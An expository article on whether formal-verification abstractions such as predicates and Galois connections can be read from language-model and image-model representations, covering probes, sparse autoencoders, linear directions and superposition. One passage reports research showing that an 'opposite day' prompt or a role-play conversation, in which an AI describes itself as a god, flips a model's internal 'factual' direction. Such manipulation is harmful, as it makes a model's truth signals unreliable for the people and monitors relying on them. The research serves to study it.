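# Whether formal-methods abstractions can be recovered from the representations of language models and diffusion models

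## What formal methods need from an abstraction, and what a model's representation is

Formal methods are mathematical techniques for proving that a computer system does what its designers require. The designers write each requirement in a formal language as a specification, which is a property that the system must satisfy. Industry uses such proofs mainly for safety-critical software, such as the software in trains and aircraft. Real systems have too many states to examine one by one, so a proof usually relies on an abstraction, a simplified description of the system's states chosen so that anything proved about the description is also true of the system.

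Language models and image generators use a different kind of simplified description. For each input they compute a representation, which is a vector, or list of numbers. Researchers can read many human concepts from these vectors, where a concept is a property or category that people name in ordinary language, such as "mammal" or "red". The models learned these concepts from data. The question is whether their representations contain anything that could serve as an abstraction in the formal sense, so that one could state a specification in terms of "pedestrian" or "red" and prove something about it. The answer depends heavily on what counts as an abstraction, which formal methods define exactly.

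### The two maps and the soundness condition

The standard theory is abstract interpretation, which Patrick and Radhia Cousot introduced in the late 1970s. It relates two ordered collections. One contains sets of concrete states, ordered by inclusion. The other contains abstract descriptions, ordered by precision. Two maps connect them, and *Structural abstract interpretation, A formal study using Coq* (2008) gives them in plain terms. The map γ takes a description to the set of all states that it represents. The map α takes a set of states to the smallest description that covers it. The pair has to satisfy

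S ⊆ γ(a) if and only if α(S) ⊑ a

for every set of states S and every description a, where ⊑ means "is at least as precise as". Mathematicians call such a pair a Galois connection. One consequence is that going up with α and back down with γ never loses a state, though it usually adds some.

*Constructive Galois Connections* (Darais and Van Horn, 2018) uses odd and even numbers as its example. A description is a set of labels drawn from "odd" and "even". For instance, α({2, 8}) = {even}, and γ({even}) is the set of all even numbers. But α({2, 3}) = {odd, even}, which excludes no numbers.

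Systems also change state. Let f take a set of states to the states that the system reaches from them in one step, and let f♯ be the analyst's abstract version of that step, which works on descriptions only. The abstract step is sound when

α(f(γ(a))) ⊑ f♯(a) for every description a,

or, more briefly, α∘f∘γ ⊑ f♯. In words: take a description, unfold it into all the states it covers, run the real system one step from each of them, and summarise where they land. The abstract step must produce a description at least that broad. Soundness in general is the property that an abstraction covers every behaviour of the real system, so that a proof cannot miss a violation. One uncovered state is enough to destroy it. Darais and Van Horn list four equivalent forms of the condition, counting this one. Another is f(S) ⊆ γ(f♯(α(S))) for every set of states S, and an analyst can prove whichever is easiest.

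Suppose a counter starts at 1 and adds 2 at each step, and the specification is that it never equals 4. In the odd-or-even abstraction, the start is α({1}) = {odd}. The analyst sets f♯({odd}) = {odd}, which is sound because γ({odd}) is the set of all odd numbers, adding 2 to each gives odd numbers again, and α maps these to {odd}. The abstract system returns to its starting state after one step, and that step represents infinitely many steps of the real counter. Since 4 is not in γ({odd}), the counter never equals 4.

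The same counter can also be described by intervals, where [l, h] covers every integer from l to h. The start is [1, 1] and the next value is [3, 3]. The analysis must cover both, and the smallest interval that does so is [1, 3], which contains 2, a value the counter never takes. Adding 2 to [1, 3] gives [3, 5], and merging these two intervals gives [1, 5], which also contains 4. The intervals keep growing towards [1, ∞). That result is sound because it contains every value the counter takes, but it cannot exclude 4. The loss of information comes from merging the intervals, since adding 2 to an interval is exact.

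Because the intervals keep growing, the computation also never ends. *Basic Concepts of Abstract Interpretation* (Cousot and Cousot, 2004) uses widening to solve this problem for a similar program, a counter that starts at 0 and adds 1 forever. When a bound keeps moving, the analysis replaces it with a preset value such as infinity. The result is less precise but still sound.

Which abstraction is better depends on the specification. The interval [1, ∞) proves that the counter never equals −3, which parity cannot do because −3 is odd. Soundness alone is easy to achieve. Darais and Van Horn point out that an analyser that answers "odd or even" to every question is sound. They call an abstract step optimal if it equals α∘f∘γ, meaning that it loses no more information than the choice of descriptions requires. Cousot and Cousot accept incomplete abstract answers but insist that they be sound,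 which makes sense because an incomplete analysis can raise a false alarm, while an unsound one can give a false guarantee.

### Predicate abstraction, model checking and synthesis

In the counter example, somebody had to think of parity, and predicate abstraction makes that choice more systematic. A predicate is a statement that is true or false of a state or input, such as "x is odd". The tool groups states by which predicates hold of them, so n predicates give at most 2ⁿ abstract states. *Predicate Abstraction for Program Verification* describes the result as a map from a set of states to a superset built from the chosen predicates; more predicates allow a tighter superset. New predicates come from failed proofs. Suppose the tool has only "x ≥ 1" and "x = 4". The starting value 1 belongs to the group "at least 1 and different from 4". That group also contains 2, and 2 + 2 = 4, so the abstract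 system has a step from the initial group to the forbidden one. The tool replays this step on the real counter, finds that 1 goes to 3, and discards the alarm as spurious. It then looks for a predicate that separates 1 from 2, and "x is odd" completes the proof. Microsoft built a checker for Windows device drivers on this loop of failed proofs and new predicates.

Model checking is the search that such tools run on the abstract system. ("Model" here means a model of the system under study and has nothing to do with machine learning.) Lemesle, Lehmann and Le Gall (2025), in *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT*, describe it as representing a program as a system of states and transitions and checking whether that system satisfies a formal property. The property often comes in temporal logic, a formal language for properties over time. A specification for a self-driving car might be

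□(pedestrian → ◇ stopped)

where □ means "always", → means "if … then" and ◇ means "eventually". At every moment, if there is a pedestrian ahead, the car is stopped then or at some later moment. If the property fails, the checker returns a counterexample, in this case a run in which a pedestrian appears and the car never stops afterwards. If the property holds on a sound abstraction, it holds on the real system. Temporal logic has exact rules for □, ◇ and →, and none for "pedestrian". It presupposes that the word is simply true or false in every state.

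Synthesis instead searches for a system that satisfies a given specification. A simple example is finding a step size k such that a counter starting at 1 never equals 4. The values 1 and 3 fail, but 2 works because the counter always stays odd. When the system faces an environment it does not control, such as pedestrians, the synthesised controller must satisfy the formula whatever the environment does, so the search resembles looking for a winning strategy in a game. Synthesis depends even more on correct predicates than verification does, since the search will accept a program that satisfies the formula only because a predicate is wrong somewhere. In *Logic and Neural Networks* (Belle, Benedikt and colleagues, 2025), the record of a research seminar, Armando Solar-Lezama of MIT credits language models with making previously intractable synthesis problems solvable. But a model can write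 candidate programs for a separate tool to check without its internal vectors having any particular property.

### How models turn words into vectors

A language model starts from a fixed vocabulary of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and a table that assigns each token a vector. When a vector stands for a whole word, sentence or image, researchers also call it an embedding. Otsuka (2024), in *What Machine Learning Tells Us About the Mathematical Structure of Concepts*, explains the idea with word2vec, an early, simple system. If the vocabulary has 10,000 words, each word enters the network as a list of 10,000 numbers, one of them 1 and the rest 0, and a middle layer compresses this list to a few hundred numbers. After training, words with similar meanings have vectors that point in similar directions, and the cosine of the angle between two vectors measures how similar they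 are. Some arithmetic on the vectors also works. For example, subtracting "male" from "king" and adding "female" gives a vector close to "queen".

Current language models take token vectors from a table and pass them through many layers. Each layer updates a token's vector using the vectors of other tokens, so "bank" ends up with different vectors beside "river" and beside "loan". The final vectors determine the probabilities of the next token. A word therefore has no single representation, and an experimenter has to specify the layer and the context.

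A text-to-image diffusion model generates an image by starting from pure noise and removing it step by step with a denoising network, guided by a text prompt. Developers train this network by adding random noise to captioned images and having it estimate the noise from the noisy image and the caption. A text encoder, often a language model or the text half of a model trained to match captions with images, turns the prompt into vectors, which the denoising network takes in at every step. A concept may therefore appear in the text vectors or in the denoising network's internal vectors, which change from one step to the next.

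As Otsuka notes, the individual dimensions of these vectors arise in training and usually have no specific meaning. Researchers mostly use two tools to find out what the vectors contain.

A probe is a small classifier trained to read a property from a model's representations. The researcher collects inputs with known labels, such as sentences about living people and sentences about dead people, and records the vector h that the model computes for each. The researcher then fits weights w and a constant b so that w·h + b is positive for one group and negative for the other. Accuracy on new inputs measures how well the probe can read the property. The probe is separate from the model, so high accuracy does not establish that the model uses the property.

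A sparse autoencoder needs no labels. It is a network trained to rewrite a representation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary:

h ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Each dᵢ is a fixed direction, and each fᵢ is the strength of that feature for a given input. The dictionary usually has many more directions than h has dimensions, but training penalises activity, so nearly all the strengths are zero for any one input. People name a feature by looking at the inputs that activate it. This decomposition has two shortcomings for formal use. Each fᵢ is a quantity, so someone must pick a threshold before it can be treated as true or false. The features also leave part of h unexplained, which is why the equation uses ≈.

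Otsuka distinguishes a "feature-first" approach to concepts, which builds them from familiar properties, from a "representation-first" approach, which learns the representation and interprets it later. He compares using both to digging a tunnel from both ends. A probe tests a learned representation for a familiar property, whereas a sparse autoencoder starts from the representation alone, and people still have to match its features to something they recognise.

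### What kind of mathematical object a concept is

This reflects an older disagreement about whether concepts have the structure that logic requires. Otsuka classifies accounts of concepts from philosophy, psychology and machine learning by the mathematics that suits each one.

Formal methods work with concepts in the classical sense, which Otsuka traces to Aristotle. On this view, people form concepts by leaving out differences. For example, ignoring what distinguishes humans, tigers and dogs leaves the concept "mammal". Each concept has an extent, the things it applies to, and an intent, the properties that define it. A concept with more properties applies to fewer things, and Otsuka remarks that the relation between extents and intents is itself a Galois connection. The concepts form a concept lattice, an ordering from general to specific in which any two have a nearest common generalisation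 and a nearest common specialisation.

Wittgenstein doubted that most concepts have defining properties. Football, Go and Tetris are games, but it is hard to name anything that all games share beyond a network of partial resemblances. The similarity account represents things as points in a space and a concept as a cluster, possibly without a sharp edge. It explains why people take longer to classify an eel as a fish than to classify a trout as one, which the classical view cannot explain, and it is the account that word embeddings fit best. Proofs consist of long chains of implications, and they work because implication carries over from step to step. If every dog is a mammal and every mammal is an animal, then every dog is an animal. Similarity does not carry over in this way. In Otsuka's example, a person may resemble a grandfather on one side and a grandmother on the other who look nothing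 like each other, so the first and last items in a long chain of resemblances may not be similar.

The nineteenth-century philosopher Hermann Lotze thought of a concept as a rule for how features fit together, rather than a mere list of them. An animal's breathing, for example, has to suit its way of moving. In a representation space, such a rule confines the concept's instances to a surface, and some image models can smoothly change a face with glasses into one without by moving along it. Another account identifies a concept by the changes that leave it intact, as a face remains a face when it turns. That tradition provides a definition of disentanglement that is useful for program variables. Suppose the possible changes split into independent kinds G₁ × … × Gₙ. A representation space is disentangled if it splits to match, into Z₁ × … × Zₙ, so that each kind of change affects only its own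 part. An assignment in a program behaves this way, since x := x + 2 changes x and leaves y alone.

These accounts can all be partly true of the same model. A concept that forms a cluster may still have a boundary sharp enough to serve as a predicate, at least over the inputs that matter for a given specification. Whether it does has to be tested, and the classical view's failure as a theory of human concepts does not answer the question.

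### The requirements

Geffner (2021), in *Target Languages (vs. Inductive Biases) for Learning to Act and Plan*, argues that researchers should choose a formal language with a known meaning in advance and learn representations over it, rather than rely on whatever emerges inside a trained network. His example is an agent that delivers objects in a grid. The action "pick" has preconditions (the object is in the agent's cell and its hand is empty) and effects (it holds the object and its hand is no longer empty), and the same description works for any number of objects and any grid size. Geffner's advice is about training systems, but it applies equally to examining existing ones, and the definitions so far give six things to look for.

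| Requirement | In the counter example | What it would take in a learned representation |
|---|---|---|
| Predicates with fixed truth conditions | "x is odd" is true or false of each number by one rule | A reading of "red" that follows the same rule in every context |
| An order from general to specific | "x = 3" implies "x is odd" | Wherever "dog" holds, "mammal" holds |
| Connectives | "odd and at least 1" holds exactly when both parts hold | A fixed way to compute "not red" or "red and round" from the parts |
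| Variables and state changes | x goes from 1 to 3 and is still x | A place that holds the value of x and updates when the value changes |
| A causal role in the model | The next value depends on the present one | Editing the represented value changes the output to match |
| Soundness | No reachable value falls outside the description | No case, however rare, that the abstraction fails to cover |

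Vector arithmetic alone does not meet the requirement for connectives. *Lattice Deduction Transformers* (Davis, Haller and colleagues, 2026) contrasts the "king" and "queen" sum with the operations that deduction needs, where "king or queen" should give something like "royalty", and "royalty and woman" should give "queen". Similarly, "odd and odd" means the same as "odd", but adding a vector to itself doubles its length.

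The causal role requirement rarely comes up in ordinary program verification, because the analyst derives f♯ from the program's code. With a neural network, the researcher usually finds a concept by matching vectors against external labels, and then has to show separately that the network's computation uses it.

### Presence, structure and proof

People often confuse three questions: whether a representation contains the information, whether that information has the formal structure in the table, and whether a proof can rely on it.

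The presence of a property in a model's representation is the easiest thing to show and the least informative. If a probe can tell odd from even using a model's vectors for numbers, the vectors contain parity, but so did the last digit of the input. Structure is harder to show, because the probe's parity reading would have to stay the same after the model adds 2, and the reading for "odd and greater than 10" would have to follow from the readings for "odd" and "greater than 10".

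A proof needs all this to hold without exception. Davis and colleagues built a system that has the structure of an abstraction but not the proof. They trained a small transformer, the type of network behind current language models, to solve Sudoku puzzles, and constrained its state between passes to a lattice whose elements give the set of digits still possible for each cell. Both maps are explicit. Given a set of complete grids, α collects the digits that each cell takes in any of them, and γ returns all the grids that the digit sets allow. The model solved 99.999% of 422,786 test puzzles and gave 4 wrong answers in 1.27 million evaluations. Davis and colleagues nevertheless state that the learned deduction step carries no guarantee of soundness, and they treat soundness as something to measure. A proof therefore can't use the network's elimination of a digit as a premise, despite this accuracy.

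For learned concepts, a Galois connection is also too easy to obtain. Darais and Van Horn observe that any function from states to labels induces a matching map back, which sends each label to the set of states that receive it. Even an inaccurate pedestrian probe therefore has a valid γ, which maps "pedestrian" to the set of images that the probe labels "pedestrian". With enough computing power, one might prove theorems about that set, although Belle and colleagues report that verification does not yet scale to very deep networks. Such theorems would be about the images the probe labels "pedestrian", not the actual pedestrians in the car's specification.

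Lemesle and colleagues show that a condition is easier to formalize when a network's inputs have a clear physical meaning. For a network that advises aircraft on avoiding collisions, the condition "the intruder is distant and much slower" translates into three inequalities on the distance and the two speeds, which a verifier can use directly. They have no such inequalities for "there is a pedestrian on the image", and they call the definition of a pedestrian on an image an open question.

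## Concepts as directions and thresholds

A predicate needs a rule that makes it true or false of every input. The simplest rule that researchers apply to a model's representations uses a direction w and a threshold t, and counts the concept as true whenever

w·h > t

where h is the vector that the model computes for the input. This is a probe with its constant moved to the other side (t = −b). The rule cuts the representation space in two along a flat boundary, and every vector on one side counts as "red", say. Researchers find w by fitting it to labelled examples, or they take the average vector of the examples that have the concept and subtract the average vector of those that lack it.

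Such a predicate always has a definite truth value, but that value may not track the concept. Changing the context is a hard test of whether it does.

### A predicate that flips with the context

Suppose a model's vectors have two dimensions, and the predicate "this answer is factual" has direction w = (2, 1) and threshold t = 4. A researcher records the vector the model computes when it reads each answer to the question "Can sound travel through a vacuum?", once with nothing before the question and once after a long conversation.

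| Context | Answer | h | w·h | "Factual"? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | (3, 1) | 7 | True |
| None | Yes | (0, 1) | 1 | False |
| After the conversation | No | (1, 1) | 3 | False |
| After the conversation | Yes | (2, 1) | 5 | True |

Sound still cannot travel through a vacuum, and w and t have stayed the same. The conversation moved the vectors across the boundary.

A direction that separates factual from non-factual answers in one context can reverse in another. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, working mainly with Gemma 3, a Google language model with 27 billion parameters. They wrote yes/no questions with known answers, recorded the model's vector as it read "yes" or "no", and fitted a direction that separated factual answers from non-factual ones. With no prior conversation,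 the direction also cleanly separated answers to science questions that they had not used to fit it. Then they told the model that it was "opposite day" and showed it a couple of reversed answers. The false answers now scored higher on the "factual" direction than the true ones. A direction for ethics flipped in the same way.

That direction may have tracked only the answer the model was supposed to give, which is normally the factual one. Lampinen and colleagues therefore refitted the direction with opposite-day prompts in the training data, so that it had to yield the right verdict with and without the instruction. They then replayed two longer conversations, one about whether an AI is conscious and one in which an AI talks about chakras and ends up describing itself as a god. Scores for basic science questions stayed roughly the same, but scores for questions on the topic of the conversation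 inverted. The effect was much weaker when the context was a science fiction story presented as a story.

Adding opposite day to the training data therefore did not make the predicate reliable under role-play, and there is no obvious end to the list of other contexts one would have to add. The predicate's stability on the science questions is somewhat reassuring, but checking it only on generic facts would miss the failure.

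### Three claims called "linear"

The usual justification for the recipe is the linear representation hypothesis, the claim that models represent concepts as directions in representation space. The idea goes back to word arithmetic such as "king" − "man" + "woman" ≈ "queen", and the term became popular after 2022. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby et al., 2026) counted 612 papers that used it by December 2025, 447 of them from that year.

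The word "linear" covers at least three different claims, which Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh (2026), in *Do vision models know that three is three?*, set apart. Take the concept of shape, with the values "circle" and "square":

- Separability: some flat boundary has all the circles on one side and all the squares on the other.
- A consistent direction: there is a fixed vector v such that turning a circle into a square, with everything else left alone, always moves h by some multiple of v.
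- Additivity: the move is exactly v every time, so that h is a sum of parts, one for each concept.

A threshold can separate two classes even if changing an input from one class to the other does not move its vector in a consistent direction. Suppose a red circle has the vector (0, 0), a red square (2, 6), a blue circle (0, 6) and a blue square (2, 0). The rule "first coordinate greater than 1" separates squares from circles. But turning a red circle into a square moves the vector by (2, 6), while turning a blue circle into a square moves it by (2, −6). The cosine between these moves is −0.8, so they point in roughly opposite directions.

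A researcher who had seen only red shapes would probably choose w = (2, 6), with the threshold halfway between the two red points, at 20. The blue circle then scores 36 and counts as a square, while the blue square scores 4 and counts as a circle. The probe is perfect on red shapes and wrong on every blue one. (A consistent direction does not imply additivity either, since the moves could be (1, 0) for red shapes and (3, 0) for blue ones.)

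Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, give a formula for this kind of failure. If c is the cosine between the concept's directions in two contexts, a probe that a researcher fits in one context and applies in the other has an error rate of about

Φ(−c·d / 2σ)

where d is the distance between the average circle and the average square in the new context, σ is the spread of scores around those averages, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The formula assumes bell-shaped scores and a threshold recentred for the new context. If d is four times σ, a cosine of 1 gives an error of about 2%, a cosine of 0.5 gives 16%, and a cosine of 0 gives 50%, which is guessing. So a direction can be fairly consistent and still make a poor predicate.

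The misalignment comes from interactions between concepts. In the four-point example, shape on its own moves a vector by 1 either way along the first axis, while the combination of shape and colour moves it by 3 along the second. Yang and colleagues define a ratio ν, which in this example is 3²/1² = 9. The cosine is then (1 − ν)/(1 + ν) = −0.8, as before. For a simplified network whose training they solve exactly, they prove that the directions end up perfectly aligned only if the interaction is absent from the inputs or from the training targets. Labels that name shape and colour separately meet this condition. But when they trained a deep image network on pictures of coloured 3D shapes, alignment rose and fell during training and levelled off well below 1.

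### Whether vision models have one direction for "three"

Sonthalia and colleagues looked for the same problem in existing models. They tested whether 46 vision encoders, networks that turn an image into a vector, represent a change of concept with the same direction in images that look nothing alike. One change was in number, from two to three, shown with handwritten digits, raised fingers, dots or rendered spheres. The nine other changes included clean to dirty, young to old and dog to horse.

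No handwritten 2 and 3 differ only in number, so within each group they paired the "two" images with the "three" images to minimize the total distance between partners, and recorded the difference between the vectors in each pair. The average difference is the group's direction for "two to three". They scored this direction by its average cosine with differences left out of the average, or with differences from another group, and compared that score with the score on randomly paired images.

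The direction beat the random baseline in 99.1% of 2,530 tests within a single group, but in only 52.2% of 13,984 tests across groups. For the concept of number, the figures were 100% and 46.9%. A model can evidently learn "three" separately for digits and for fingers without connecting them.

Some concepts do much better. Dog to horse carried over in 99.3% of tests and young to old in 94.6%, compared with 18.3% for dry to wet. Sonthalia and colleagues suggest that the visual cue stays the same for some concepts. A horse has the same shape in a photograph and in a sketch, and wrinkles show age on both faces and hands, but a written numeral and three raised fingers share no such cue.

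The type of model matters too. In an encoder trained on labelled images, 8 of the 12 cross-group comparisons for number were indistinguishable from chance. In CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, all 12 were above chance. But random vectors in a space with hundreds of dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so even a small cosine can be above chance. CLIP's cosines for number were between 0.51 and 0.74 within groups and between 0.08 and 0.29 across them. This suggests a weak common direction for "three", which is far from the single rule that a predicate requires. Models with more consistent directions within groups also tended to have more consistent directions across them, so better encoders may narrow the gap, although the study does not establish causation. The pairs are also only approximate, and a poor match lowers the cosine even if the model has a clean direction.

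### The causal inner product

Cosines depend on an inner product, the rule that defines lengths and angles in a space. Most studies use the ordinary dot product without comment, but this choice is somewhat arbitrary for language models.

At its final layer, a language model has a vector λ for the context and a vector γ for each possible next token, and the probability of a token depends on the product λ·γ. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) explains that replacing every γ by Aγ and every λ by A⁻ᵀλ, where A is any invertible matrix and A⁻ᵀ is its inverse transpose, leaves all these products unchanged. The model's probabilities therefore stay the same, but the angles between token vectors can change greatly.

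For example, let the difference between "queen" and "king" be u = (1, 0), a direction for gender, and let the difference between a French word and its English equivalent be v = (1, 1), a direction for language. The angle between them is 45°. The matrix A with rows (1, −1) and (0, 1) turns u into (1, 0) and v into (0, 1), which are at right angles. Contexts are transformed by the inverse transpose of A, so the context λ = (2, 3) becomes (2, 5). Its products with the gender and language directions are 2 and 5 both before and after the change, so the model's behaviour can't determine whether the angle between those directions is 45° or 90°.

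Kiho Park, Yo Joong Choe and Victor Veitch proposed choosing an inner product that puts the directions of causally separable concepts at right angles, which they call a causal inner product. Two concepts are causally separable if each can vary without the other, as gender and language can. In the example, the causal inner product is the dot product after applying A.

The choice matters in practice because a concept needs one vector for measuring it and another for changing it. The dot product λ·u measures gender in a context. Adding u = (1, 0) to λ raises both λ·u and λ·v by 1, so the output becomes more French as well as more feminine. The causal inner product gives a different vector, AᵀAu = (1, −1), and adding it to λ raises λ·u by 1 but leaves λ·v unchanged. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theory about language models, credits the causal inner product with connecting probing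 to steering (changing a model's output by adding a vector to its representations).

The construction needs pairs of single tokens that differ in one concept, but *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) points out that truthfulness has no such pairs, and that one pair may correspond to several concepts at once. Lee and colleagues add that the theory covers only the final layer, whereas experiments tend to find the clearest linear structure in the middle layers, and nobody has fully explained why. Park and colleagues found separable concepts at right angles in real models, but Lee and colleagues report the objection that random vectors in high dimensions are nearly perpendicular anyway, and that whitening, which rescales a space so that its points vary equally in all directions, can also make random vectors nearly perpendicular.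 Right angles are therefore weak evidence that a model treats two concepts as independent.

### What a testable claim has to specify

Lee and colleagues doubt that the linear representation hypothesis, as usually stated, is a scientific hypothesis. Its strong form holds that networks represent every feature they use as a direction. Some language models place the days of the week on a circle, and some arrange numbers in a spiral, which counts against the strong form. The weak form makes the claim about only some features, so finding a feature that isn't a direction can't refute it.

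When the seven days of the week lie on a circle, "is Wednesday" can still be a threshold on a direction, because a straight line can separate any one of the points from the other six. But no single direction represents moving from one day to the next. That move is a rotation, so the step from Monday to Tuesday points a different way from the step from Thursday to Friday.

As a remedy, Lee and colleagues propose that each claim should name a model, a place in the model, a precisely defined feature and a set of data. Their examples show how much each choice matters. GloVe, an early set of word embeddings, solved 75% of the analogies on one test and under 30% on a larger one. In a network trained on moves in the board game Othello, linear probes could tell black pieces from white ones only 62–75% of the time. When the probes instead classified pieces as "mine" or "yours", accuracy rose to 99%,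 so the network did have a clean representation of the board that the black-or-white probes had failed to detect.

Under the proposed definition, a feature has a linear representation at a given place if some linear readout keeps the average error over the data within a stated tolerance. The definition does not require the model to use that representation to produce its output. It is a clear improvement on the slogan, but a low average error can hide rare failures, and a sound abstraction allows no failures. Rare features may also be less likely to have linear representations at all. The survey cites work in which the relation between countries and capitals was linear but the relation between companies and chief executives was not, apparently because countries and their capitals occur together much more often in the training text.

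Yao, Li and Liu (2026) argue in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that the hypothesis is a family of claims, which differ in which changes of coordinates they treat as mere redescription. If all the representations are rewritten as h′ = Ah, for an invertible matrix A, a steering vector v that is added to h becomes Av, while the weights w of a probe become A⁻ᵀw. Steering vectors and probe weights are therefore different kinds of object, and converting one into the other in a principled way requires an inner product. Yet because both are lists of numbers of the same length, researchers routinely add probe weights to representations or compute cosines between probes and steering vectors.

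Yao and colleagues also list which properties each change of coordinates preserves. Any invertible change preserves whether one subspace contains another. Rotation and uniform rescaling preserve cosines, but stretching in one direction does not, and even uniform rescaling changes lengths. By the same reasoning, a predicate's output is the same in any coordinates, because w·h > t gives the same answer as long as w changes to match. Stretching can make perpendicular directions no longer perpendicular, so perpendicularity is not a reliable argument that two concepts are independent.

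Yao and colleagues accept that a trained model has one particular set of weights and that its angles are facts about that model. But they say researchers must show that the angles stay the same across separate training runs before claiming anything more general.

### Superposition and polysemantic features

Models can also store more concepts than their vectors have dimensions, which researchers call superposition. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage et al., 2022) studied this in very small networks, including one that had to store five features in two dimensions, which have room for only two perpendicular directions. When the features were sparse, meaning few were active at once, the network could store extra ones by letting their directions overlap.

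This overlap can make a predicate false when its feature is present, or true when it is absent. Suppose five feature directions are spread evenly around a circle, 72° apart, and a predicate counts the first feature as present if its reading exceeds 0.5. When only the first feature is active, at strength 1, the reading is 1. If a feature whose direction is 144° away is also active at strength 1, the reading falls to 0.19 and the predicate becomes false, although the first feature is still present. If the first feature is absent and a neighbouring one is active at strength 2, the reading is 0.62 and the predicate is true. No threshold fixes this in general, because the reading also depends on which other features are active and how strongly.

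*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that a network can tolerate such errors because, when features are sparse, most of the possible collisions never occur at the same time. Rare features are therefore natural candidates for superposition, while frequent or safety-critical ones may need cleaner directions. Training does not guarantee these cleaner directions, because it optimizes average prediction quality and a safety-critical feature may well be rare.

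A related problem is that individual neurons, which are single coordinates of a representation, are often polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. The book's example is a neuron that fires for city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names. A predicate based on that neuron would have a precise truth value, but nobody could state its truth condition. Superposition can cause polysemanticity, but *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) stresses that the two are different. A neuron can also be polysemantic because the model's concept directions do not line up with its coordinates, in which case a better choice of direction would solve the problem. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) also cautions that polysemantic neurons do not prove superposition.

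Sparse autoencoders are the usual response to polysemantic neurons, and according to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, many of the features they find are substantially less polysemantic. But labelling a feature "city" does not specify how it behaves on borderline cases. Some features also fail to fire on instances of their concept because a more specific feature fires instead, a problem called absorption.

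### Representations as mixtures of log-probabilities

So far the threshold t has been a matter of convenience. Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Component Analysis*, offer a theory that would give it a meaning. They assume that hidden concepts, such as tense, topic or sentiment, generate both a text and its next token. They then prove that a model trained to predict the next token ends up with representations of roughly the form

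h ≈ A·(log-probabilities of all the concepts' values, given the text) + b

where A is a fixed matrix. These are posterior probabilities, meaning how likely each value of a concept is once one has seen the text. If the past tense has probability 0.9 given the text, then log 0.9 is one of the numbers that A mixes together.

For a concept with two values, the natural predicate is then "more likely true than false", and the threshold is zero on the difference between the two log-probabilities. This account also helps explain the flips in Gemma 3, because a representation would reflect what is probable given everything in the context, and a conversation is evidence about what kind of text comes next. However, a predicate built this way would follow the text, so it might not match a specification about things in the world, such as pedestrians or sound waves.

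The theorem assumes that the vectors for different output tokens are varied enough to span the space, that the text leaves almost no uncertainty about the concepts, and that no single token shifts the probabilities of the concepts too much. The first condition is easy to satisfy. The second is awkward for predicates because it rules out borderline cases, where the choice of threshold matters most.

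If the theorem holds, extracting a concept means undoing the mixture. This has no unique solution, because many different matrices and sets of log-probabilities give the same h, and the ambiguity is worse when there are more concepts than dimensions. Liu and colleagues narrow the possibilities by assuming that few concepts are active in any one text, which is also the assumption behind sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder pushes its features towards zero. Here the features stand for log-probabilities, and a log-probability of zero means a probability of 1, so pushing them towards zero would push every concept towards certainty. Liu and colleagues therefore convert the features to something close to probabilities first and make those sparse.

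Liu and colleagues tested the method on small models, with at most 2.8 billion parameters. Its features correlated at about 0.70–0.80 with the output of probes trained on pairs of texts that differ in one concept, compared with 0.60–0.70 for sparse autoencoders. This is encouraging, but the probes only estimate the log-probabilities, and Liu and colleagues justify them with the same theorem. On 113 classification tasks with few training examples, the method's features often did better than those of sparse autoencoders, though not by a statistically significant margin.

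### When a high score is evidence

All of this assumes that a successful probe has found the property it was trained on. *LLMs Explain't* (Abdelhalim, Edinger and colleagues, 2026) reports that a common method of reading properties from word embeddings produces high scores for the wrong reasons. The evidence comes from experiments in *Prediction is not Explanation* (Herasimchyk, Abdelhalim and colleagues, 2025).

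The method uses lists of properties that people associate with words. One list covers 541 nouns and 2,526 properties; for "raven", these include "bird" and "animal". For another, people rated 535 words on scales such as brightness. Researchers train a mapping from a model's word vectors to these properties and test it on new words. If the mapping predicts their properties well, the researchers conclude that the vectors contain the properties. Herasimchyk and colleagues repeated this with the input-layer vectors of BERT, an older language model, and then replaced the real properties with various kinds of nonsense.

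| What the mapping had to predict | Property list (F1 score) | Ratings (rank correlation) |
|---|---|---|
| Real properties | 0.25 | 0.74 |
| Real properties, from the properties themselves | 0.27 | 0.90 |
| Real properties, but with random categories | 0.23 | not tested |
| Differences in word length | 0.01 | 0.71 |
| Shuffled properties | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Random numbers | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The most damaging result is that ratings based on the difference in length between the word and the name of the scale were almost as predictable as real ratings of meaning. On the property list, the score only reaches 0.27 even with perfect information, partly because 67% of the properties each belong to only one word, and no method can learn those from other words.

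Shuffled properties score well below real ones (0.10 against 0.25, and 0.30 against 0.74), although Abdelhalim and colleagues write that they score nearly as well. The test with random categories is also weaker than it looks. It changed a raven's category to fruit or building but kept the raven's other properties, so the overall score could fall only a little. A score for the categories alone would have been more informative.

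The results still support the explanation that the mapping relies on similarity between words. Herasimchyk and colleagues measured how well it preserved each word's nearest neighbours, and it did clearly better on the real data than on any of the nonsense versions. For the ratings, the score was 0.56, against 0.30 for word length and 0.19 for shuffled values. BERT's vectors for similar things are close together, so the mapping can assign a raven the properties of other birds even if the raven's vector contains nothing specific to feathers. A probe for "has feathers" may in effect be a probe for "is a bird", which would give the right answer for most words but the wrong one for a feather pillow.

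These experiments do not discredit a probe trained on thousands of sentences to detect one property, because they used uncontextualised vectors, property lists in which nearly all entries are zero, and a small set of ratings. They do show which controls such a probe needs. A researcher can retrain it on meaningless labels with the same structure as the real ones, and should trust only the margin between the two scores. Predicting the labels from themselves gives the highest score the method could reach. Each property needs its own score, because an average over thousands can hide a failure on the one named in a specification. The test data should include cases where the property and those that usually accompany it do not occur together, such as feather pillows. It should also include contexts unlike those in training, since the factuality direction in Gemma 3 worked on held-out questions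 but inverted a few turns into a conversation.

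## Order between concepts, from general to specific

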